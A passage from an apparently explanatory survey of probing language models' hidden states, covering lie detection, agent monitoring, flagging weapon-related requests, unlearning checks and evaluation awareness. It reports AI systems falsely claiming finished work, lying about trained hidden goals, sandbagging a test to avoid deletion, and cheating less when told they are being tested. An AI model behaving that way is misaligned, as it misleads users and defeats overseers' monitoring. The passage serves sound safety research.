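In a simpler test, the true answers broke a formatting instruction and the false answers followed it. For example, when the instruction was to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, the true answer was "(13)" and the false answer was "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes ranked most of these pairs the wrong way round. The exception scored 0.956 but was reversed on other tests. The probes had apparently learned to detect disobedience, which coincides with lying in models trained to be honest.

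When von Klinski and colleagues added training examples in which the system prompt demanded false answers, a linear probe scored 0.976 on the characters and perfectly on the arithmetic test. This is the same kind of remedy as Jayabahu's. It works for the confusions researchers have thought of, but others probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the arithmetic test and two similar ones but only 0.171 on the characters.

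However, a probe can score low on the characters even when it works correctly. Von Klinski and colleagues count a flat-earther character's answer as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say. If the model has taken on the character's beliefs, as Gemini may have done when told it was Qwen, a probe for what the model currently believes should not flag that answer as a lie.

### Lies the model learned or chose to tell

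The lies that matter most for safety are ones that no prompt asked for. Cooney and colleagues approximated these by training 13 models to hide something. One model believed that every user was a woman. It used feminine endings when asked to translate a sentence into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. To check that it was lying and not just repeating a trained phrase, the researchers required the belief to appear in its written reasoning.

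Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe design had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on lies that prompts had asked for, but only 0.52, close to guessing, on lies that models had been trained to tell. The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, so part of the problem was the threshold. If the scores of lies and honest answers formed two bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give about 68% accuracy, which would be an improvement but still poor for a lie detector.

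A language model that read the written reasoning did better, at 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in that reasoning.

Lies that a model tells without any such training can be even harder to detect. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a detector whose AUROC for different kinds of lies combined was 0.94 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter one. At the threshold used, the detector flagged only 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's. The paper doesn't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the missed lies were subtle.

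Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on models with hidden goals, including seven models from Cooney and colleagues. They trained their probes on FIBS, a set of about 163,000 transcripts in which the text or common knowledge shows whether a statement is false. On five of eight models, their most flexible probe separated lies about a hidden goal from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.90–0.997. In one comparison, two models gave the same denial, which was true for one and a lie for the other. The probe distinguished the two almost perfectly, which a monitor with access only to the text can't do.

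This is strong evidence that hidden states can reveal lies that the text doesn't. But the probe may not have been necessary, because the models' own output scores were about as informative, as in the logic problems. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and measured the difference between its logits for "Yes" and "No". This margin had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

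The probe's AUROC was lowest, at 0.63, on a model trained to do badly on mathematics questions in English. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not have believed it had that goal when asked. When the conversation included an example of the behavior, AUROC rose to 0.93. The example may have reminded the model of its goal, but it also put evidence of the goal into the text, which makes the lie more like those in the probe's training data.

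### Monitoring agents at a low false-positive rate

A monitor that reads every step of an agent's work must raise few false alarms to be usable, so Hollinsworth and colleagues compared probes with text monitors at a false-positive rate of 1%. They gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to also do something else, such as sabotage. After each step, they inserted a question like "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and measured the difference between the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

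In two test environments, the best probe caught more harmful steps than the text monitors for each of the three largest agents. The gap was widest for Qwen3.5-397B, where the probe caught 25–28 percentage points more than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open model. AUROC showed little of this advantage. In one of the environments, the best probe scored 0.987 and the best text monitor scored 0.977.

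Some of these probes are nonlinear. On most of the larger models, the linear probes came within 0.05 AUROC of the others, but on Kimi K3 they scored 0.89, compared with 0.98 for probes that combine information from many layers and tokens. The text monitors saw neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt, whereas the probes read hidden states, which can retain traces of secret instructions. This may be a real advantage of probes, since a secret goal that a model developed by itself might also leave traces, but the experiment didn't test agents with such goals.

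The researchers supplied the answer "No", so the agent hadn't chosen to lie. A flag suggests that the model represents the step as something the user didn't request. This is useful for catching sabotage, but it isn't evidence of a plan to deceive.

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied lies that agents told unprompted. They gave nine models everyday tasks with added pressure, such as a limit on searches. When asked to clean up an inbox, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its searches and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. Another language model compared each report with the record of what the agent had seen and done. It didn't count failures that the agent admitted, and it didn't judge intent.

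A linear probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on Gemini's runs, but its detection rate depended heavily on the threshold.

| False-positive rate per harmless turn | False reports caught, of 37 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 (18.9%) |
| 2% | 21 (56.8%) |
| 5% | 37 (100%) |

A few honest runs with very high scores are enough to produce this pattern. If six of the 295 runs without a false claim outscored the 30 false reports that the probe missed at the 1% threshold, and the probe ranked every other pair correctly, AUROC would still be 0.98. The detection rates are also imprecise because there were only 37 false reports.

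When lies are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. If 5 of 10,000 answers were lies, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate and an 18.9% detection rate would raise about 100 false alarms and catch about one lie.

Gemini's hidden states are not public, so Zhang and colleagues ran the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and probed that model instead. The probe can therefore show that a model reading the transcript represents something associated with a false report, but not that Gemini knew its report was false.

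### What a flag or silence means

If a probe can decode a property that the model can't use competently, a flag may mark an honest error, as in the 305 flags above. To find the lies among them, an investigator has to look for a reason the model might have to mislead, or check whether it answers correctly when that reason is absent. An unflagged answer is more informative. If the probe reliably decodes the truth and the answer agrees with it, the model probably didn't lie on that point, though it may still have left something out. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported the songs it had added to a playlist but didn't mention that it had skipped the removals the user also asked for.

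When a model is competent but a probe can't decode the information behind that competence, the lack of a flag is very weak evidence of honesty, because the model can represent the truth in a form the probe can't read. For example, a linear probe trained to read discs in the Othello model as black or white would have missed most of the information the model had about their colors. If the probe does flag an answer in this situation, it must be detecting something other than the truth, which might be disobedience or an unusual role. Whether the flag helps catch lies then depends on how closely that other signal correlates with lying.

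A probe can decode information that the model doesn't use, so a flag shows that the truth was present in the hidden state, not that the model used it before giving a false answer. The probe may be reading a leftover copy of the prompt, as in the secret-bit game. The absence of a flag doesn't rule out lying either, since the model may use another copy of the truth that the probe doesn't read. Training a model against a probe can make the probe even less reliable, because it may change what the probe reads without stopping the lies.

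## Dangerous capabilities: what decodable knowledge says about what a model can do

Developers can use probes to flag dangerous requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, and probes already do this in commercial systems. Developers can also probe a model for dangerous knowledge to estimate what it could do if its safeguards failed. This is harder, because the model may be unable to use the knowledge a probe decodes, and it may have abilities that no probe reveals.

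### Flagging dangerous requests

Google DeepMind uses probes on Gemini, its main language model, to detect people who want help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. Anthropic tested a similar approach for biological weapons in 2025. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which asked for information about making such weapons (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). Both teams' probes use only the hidden states for the prompt, not the model's answer.

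These probes work whether or not the model could do what the user asks. A model too weak to write working malware may still clearly represent that someone is asking for it. About 2,500 of Cunningham and colleagues' test prompts had drawn harmful answers from one generation of Claude models, but the probes meant to detect them ran on an older model.

Many objections to probes also matter less here. A probe can still flag the right prompts even if it has learned to do some of the classification itself or reads a direction that the model never uses. Its errors and running cost matter more. Most requests are harmless, so, as with lie detectors, even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms. Probes add very little to the cost of running a model because they use hidden states it already computes, whereas using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a separate filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about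 25%. The performance of Cunningham and colleagues' better probes fell between that of two dedicated classifiers, which cost about 2% and 9% as much to run as the main model. They give an illustrative cost of 0.1% for the cheapest of these probes because the true figure is confidential.

Long prompts are the main difficulty. Suppose a probe scores each harmful token 1 and every other token 0, and a prompt contains 50 harmful tokens. The average score is 0.5 if the prompt has 100 tokens and 0.005 if it has 10,000. Cunningham and colleagues' averaging probe did worse than even the smallest dedicated classifier. They fixed this with a moving average,

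eₜ = 0.5·sₜ + 0.5·eₜ₋₁

where sₜ is the score of token t, and used the highest value of e anywhere in the prompt. One stray token with a score of 1 raises e only to 0.5, but four in a row raise it to 0.94, no matter how much harmless text surrounds them.

Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and that training on long prompts cost more than ten times as much. One of their designs, MultiMax, scores the tokens in several ways and adds up the highest score from each. Another takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. Both designs first pass the hidden states through a small nonlinear network, so they are not linear probes. Their best probes were about as accurate as using Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending Flash only the 8% of prompts for which the probe's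 classification was least certain gave a lower error rate than using either alone, though the error bars were wide.

Neither study shows that probes can stop a determined attacker. In Cunningham and colleagues' study, the people who wrote the attack prompts didn't know about the probes, and Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to them.

### Checking whether a model has forgotten

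Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact. Afterward, the model should no longer answer questions about that knowledge correctly. If a probe can still find the answers in the model's activations, the training may only have stopped the model from giving them.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, ran an early version of this check. Their benchmark has 4,157 multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Their unlearning method, CUT, computes the difference between a model's hidden states for "You are a novice" and "You are an expert" in a dangerous subject. It then trains the model to shift its hidden states for dangerous text in the novice direction. On the biology questions, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% for Zephyr-7B and from 76.3% to 30.9% for Yi-34B, where guessing gives 25%.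 The two models' scores on a broad exam fell by only 1.5 and 3.9 points, respectively.

Li and colleagues then trained a linear probe in every layer to pick the right option, using half of the questions, and tested it on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than guessing, and the researchers concluded that CUT had not merely hidden the knowledge. But such a probe can work only if the model has compared its knowledge with the four choices. If unlearning disrupts that comparison but leaves the fact in place, the probe will still fail.

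Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, trained a decoder at each layer to write out the answer from the hidden states, one token at a time. They used 80% of the questions about the removed material for training and the rest for testing. The decoder they describe is linear, with the same form as the model's own readout, although they present it as a stronger test than a linear probe. The main change is that it predicts the words of the answer instead of the letter of an option.

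| Benchmark | Material to remove | Model |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | invented biographies of 20 authors | Llama 3.2 1B |
| MUSE-News | BBC news articles | Llama 2 7B |
| WMDP-Bio | hazardous biology | Zephyr-7B |

One question in MUSE-News is what year Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John and David Furnish's stag party. After unlearning with a method called NPO, the model answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 gave the right answer, 2005. The decoder also recovered 2005 from models trained with two related methods, SimNPO and SAM, though those models had answered 2000 and 2001.

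On WMDP-Bio, the models' own answers scored close to zero after three of the four methods, but decoders still recovered substantial hazardous content. The fourth method was RMU, which Reisizadeh and colleagues credit to the WMDP paper. RMU had looked more effective than NPO on the multiple-choice questions, where models answered 31.2% correctly after RMU and 42.5% after NPO, but decoders recovered more hazardous content after RMU.

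Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove that a readout can hide a fact completely. Suppose that moving the final hidden state along some direction adds the same amount to every token's logit. The probabilities of the tokens don't change, so the output reveals nothing about what the model stores along that direction. More generally, if the changes in the logits differ from a common amount by at most ε per unit of movement, then

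I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε²·Var(μ)

The left side is the information about the fact S that reaches the next token Z, given the text so far C. The symbol μ is the fact's average position along the direction. The truth value was hidden in this way in the toy model whose answer depended only on x2. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not that it explains what unlearning does to real models.

The experiments have two weaknesses. First, the models often still gave the answers after unlearning. On TOFU, existing methods reduced the share of answers that contained the right information only from 26.7% to 15.6–22.4%. On MUSE-News, the models kept 61–84% of their original score on questions about the articles, although some could no longer recite the text. When the researchers sampled 64 answers to each question, these models had a leakage score of 83–93, compared with 96 before unlearning. Anyone could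 get much of this material by asking repeatedly, although some correct answers among the 64 may be lucky guesses.

Second, the paper describes no control in which the same decoder reads a model that never saw the material. The decoder trains on other questions from the same collection, so it may learn some answers from them or get better at guessing. Without that control, the scores have no floor in Garg's sense, and we can't tell how much of the recovered content came from the model.

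### A probe score that could not fall

A memorization test in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, 2026) shows why this kind of control matters. Rupa and Andy trained eight small models to memorize one secret each, such as the number 88492, then edited each model to make it forget. The edit worked on four models, lowering the probability of the secret to below 2%, but in the other four the probability stayed between 14% and nearly 100%. A probe meant to detect the memorized text scored 1.000 on all eight.

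Each model had memorized only one secret, so the probe only had to distinguish one memorized text from the controls. Different texts almost always produce different hidden states, and a linear classifier can use any such difference to separate them, so the probe should score the same on a model that had never memorized the secret. Rupa and Andy acknowledge that the probe is "saturated by construction" in this test.

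Rupa and Andy got more informative results from models that had memorized nine texts. The probe had to classify texts left out of its training, so it needed a signal that the memorized texts shared. They trained one of these models to imitate a clean model that had not memorized any fixed continuation. That model's probability of producing a secret fell to about 0.003%, but the probe was still 92.2% accurate on it, compared with at most 66.1% on the clean model. The clean model provides the missing baseline, and the difference in accuracy is good evidence that a trace of the memorized texts remained after the imitation training.

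However, that trace may not contain the secrets, because the probe detects only that the model once memorized a text, not what came next in it. Pythia-70M, a small language model that recites software licenses, also seemed able to recite without the signal. It went on reciting when Rupa and Andy deleted the probe's direction from one layer. Later layers partly rebuilt the signal, so this test doesn't fully rule out that the model uses it.

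### From decodable to able

If a decoder recovers the answer to a question about a dangerous virus, that is weak evidence that the model could help someone make a weapon. Li and colleagues warn that even a model that scores high on their benchmark may be unable to combine the facts into the necessary steps. The evidence is weaker still if only the decoder can give the answer, because the model can't yet state the fact, let alone use it in a plan.

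Recovered facts can still be dangerous if an attacker has the model's weights. The attacker could train the same decoder and read the answers from it without making the model more capable. Training would require some questions with known answers, but Reisizadeh and colleagues tested their decoders on questions that weren't used in training. A customer who sees only the model's output can't do this, so whether decodable knowledge counts as a leak depends partly on who can access the hidden states.

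### From not decodable to unable

The probe check in the WMDP paper shows the risk of inferring that a model lacks knowledge because linear probes can't find it. The probes failed on models trained with CUT, but decoders later recovered hazardous content from models trained with RMU. CUT and RMU may differ in detail, and the decoders had no clean-model control. Even so, the probes' failure rules out only a linearly decodable form of the knowledge, just as the original Othello probe ruled out only a linear code for black and white.

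An auditor can also misread a low score. Rupa and Andy trained Pythia-70M to make memorized and ordinary texts look alike along the direction their probe used. A new probe then misclassified every test text, scoring 0%. Reversing its answers makes them all correct, so a low score alone doesn't show that the information is gone. With so few texts, extreme scores can also arise by luck. When the researchers shuffled the labels and kept the best layer, reversing its answers where that helped, about one run in twenty still reached 92.9%.

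More basically, a dangerous skill may not be present in any one hidden state. To break into a computer system, an agent might write thousands of tokens, run commands and read the results, which can contain information it didn't have when the user made the request. A probe applied to the hidden states from the request would find no finished plan, even in a model that would complete the attack. The most direct way to test for such a skill is still to let the model attempt the task with good tools and enough time.

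Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their work. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested this with mathematics problems, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Without written steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for models tested earlier. More of the intermediate results must now exist only in hidden states. This makes hidden states more worth probing, but a linear probe may still be unable to read the results.

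### How much training would bring a skill out?

A model that fails a test of dangerous skills is not very reassuring if a little fine-tuning would make it pass. Decodability might help predict how much fine-tuning that would take. A linear probe on the last hidden state works like a replacement for part of the readout. If it decodes the right one-word answer, then training the readout alone, on about as many examples as the probe needed, should be enough to make the model give that answer. This gives an upper limit on the training needed, but only for short answers. It is also weaker for earlier layers, because later ones may discard the information the probe used.

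Some evidence comes from Reisizadeh and colleagues, who developed an unlearning method called PARS. It penalizes a model whenever a trained decoder can recover the removed material from the model's hidden states. They then fine-tuned the PARS model and the other unlearned models for 75 steps on a small part of that material. The table shows how closely each model's continuations of the news articles matched the real text, with higher scores for closer matches.

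| Method | After unlearning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 22.5 | 73.2 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| SURE | 0.0 | 39.5 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 |

The NPO, SAM, SURE and PARS models started at almost the same score, and PARS, which was trained to resist decoding, recovered least, as we would expect if decodable traces made relearning easier. Its advantage was smaller on questions about the same articles, where it scored 45.3 and the next-best method scored 49.5. The paper's text gives reductions of 61% and 19% relative to SAM on the two measures, but the figures in its table work out to 35% and 10%. On TOFU, PARS had no advantage over NPO after fine-tuning, as both scored 20.4.

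Fine-tuning also taught the models something new. Before unlearning, the original model scored 56.3 on reciting the articles, and two models in the table ended well above that. The test included the articles used for fine-tuning, so part of each score may come from memorizing them during fine-tuning. The fine-tuning gains on number comparison may also partly reflect new learning.

Rupa and Andy's edited models recovered their secrets after one to three steps of training on the secret itself. When they fine-tuned an edited model on other text for 50 steps, the secret did not return. The fast recovery could suggest that the edited models had kept the secrets, but the paper reports no matching test on a model that had never learned them. Their probe can't help predict how fast a model relearns a secret, because it was saturated and gave every model the same score.

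A stronger study would probe many models for many skills, then count the examples each model needs to learn each skill. It would include models that had never learned the skill, to show how quickly a model can learn it from scratch. It should also cover knowledge from ordinary pretraining, because TOFU and MUSE-News add their material by fine-tuning. In Pythia-70M, a probe for texts the model had memorized in pretraining scored about 50% on a string that Rupa and Andy had added by fine-tuning. Memorization in pretraining and in fine-tuning may therefore leave different traces, at least in a very small model.

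### Models that recognize a test

A low score on a test of dangerous skills could also mean that the model recognized the test and held back. A 2025 audit showed that models trained to underperform on purpose can be hard to tell from models that can't do better. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then failed the test on purpose to avoid deletion. A probe for the correct answers might expose a model like that, but a probe that learned to do the task itself could give the same result on a model that wasn't holding back.

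Researchers can instead probe for a model's awareness that it is being tested. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) took simple questions about whether Llama 3.3 70B was in a test and subtracted its hidden states for the "no" answer from those for the "yes" answer. The resulting direction separated test prompts from ordinary use with an AUROC of 0.816. Prompt length alone scored 0.584, the number of special characters 0.598, and a direction built from yes-or-no answers without any mention of testing 0.682.

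The score of 0.816 is probably somewhat too high, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the best of 80 layers using the same data that produced the score. They then applied the probe to prompts from four tests of deception. It classified as tests 100% of the insider-trading prompts, 94% of the prompts about deliberate underperformance, 81% of the role-plays and 37% of the prompts in a set called AI Liar.

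Llama may represent these prompts as tests, but the probe could also be reacting to their style. It tended to classify structured text as a test, and it often misclassified ordinary users' mathematics questions the same way. The main experiments also don't measure whether Llama behaves differently when the probe's score is high, so this may be another case where information is decodable but the model doesn't use it.

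Asking the model doesn't settle this either. According to IAPS, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed that it suspected a test in only 2.3% of interactions. Anyone relying on its written statements would therefore have missed most of its ability to recognize tests.

The simplest way to look for an effect on behavior is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found a large effect on one task that tempted models to cheat. Adding a sentence to the prompt that called the task part of a benchmark cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only fell from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative. The sentence may also have worked as a reminder to behave well, and the result doesn't show how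 often Fable recognizes a test without being told.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model closely related to Fable 5.2, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That leaves researchers few runs without this suspicion to use for comparison, so the figure can't show how much the suspicion changed the model's behavior. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI also found that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them, but a model may respond to monitoring without believing that its task is a test.

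In Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, an investigator used tools that read the model's hidden states, and a judge then scored the findings (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). In 43% of transcripts, the judge found that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of what the model would have done without that awareness. Without such an estimate, even a correct judgment that awareness influenced a choice doesn't show whether it made the model's behavior better or worse.

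Changing a model's internal awareness of being tested gives more direct evidence. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* summarizes a talk (Hobbhahn, 2025) in which removing this awareness increased covert harmful behavior and adding it reduced that behavior. Researchers could use the same design on tests of dangerous skills. If a model scores higher once they remove the direction for "this is a test", and removing random directions has no such effect, the model was probably holding back. If its score stays the same, it may lack the skill, or it may recognize the test through a part of the hidden state that the researchers didn't change.
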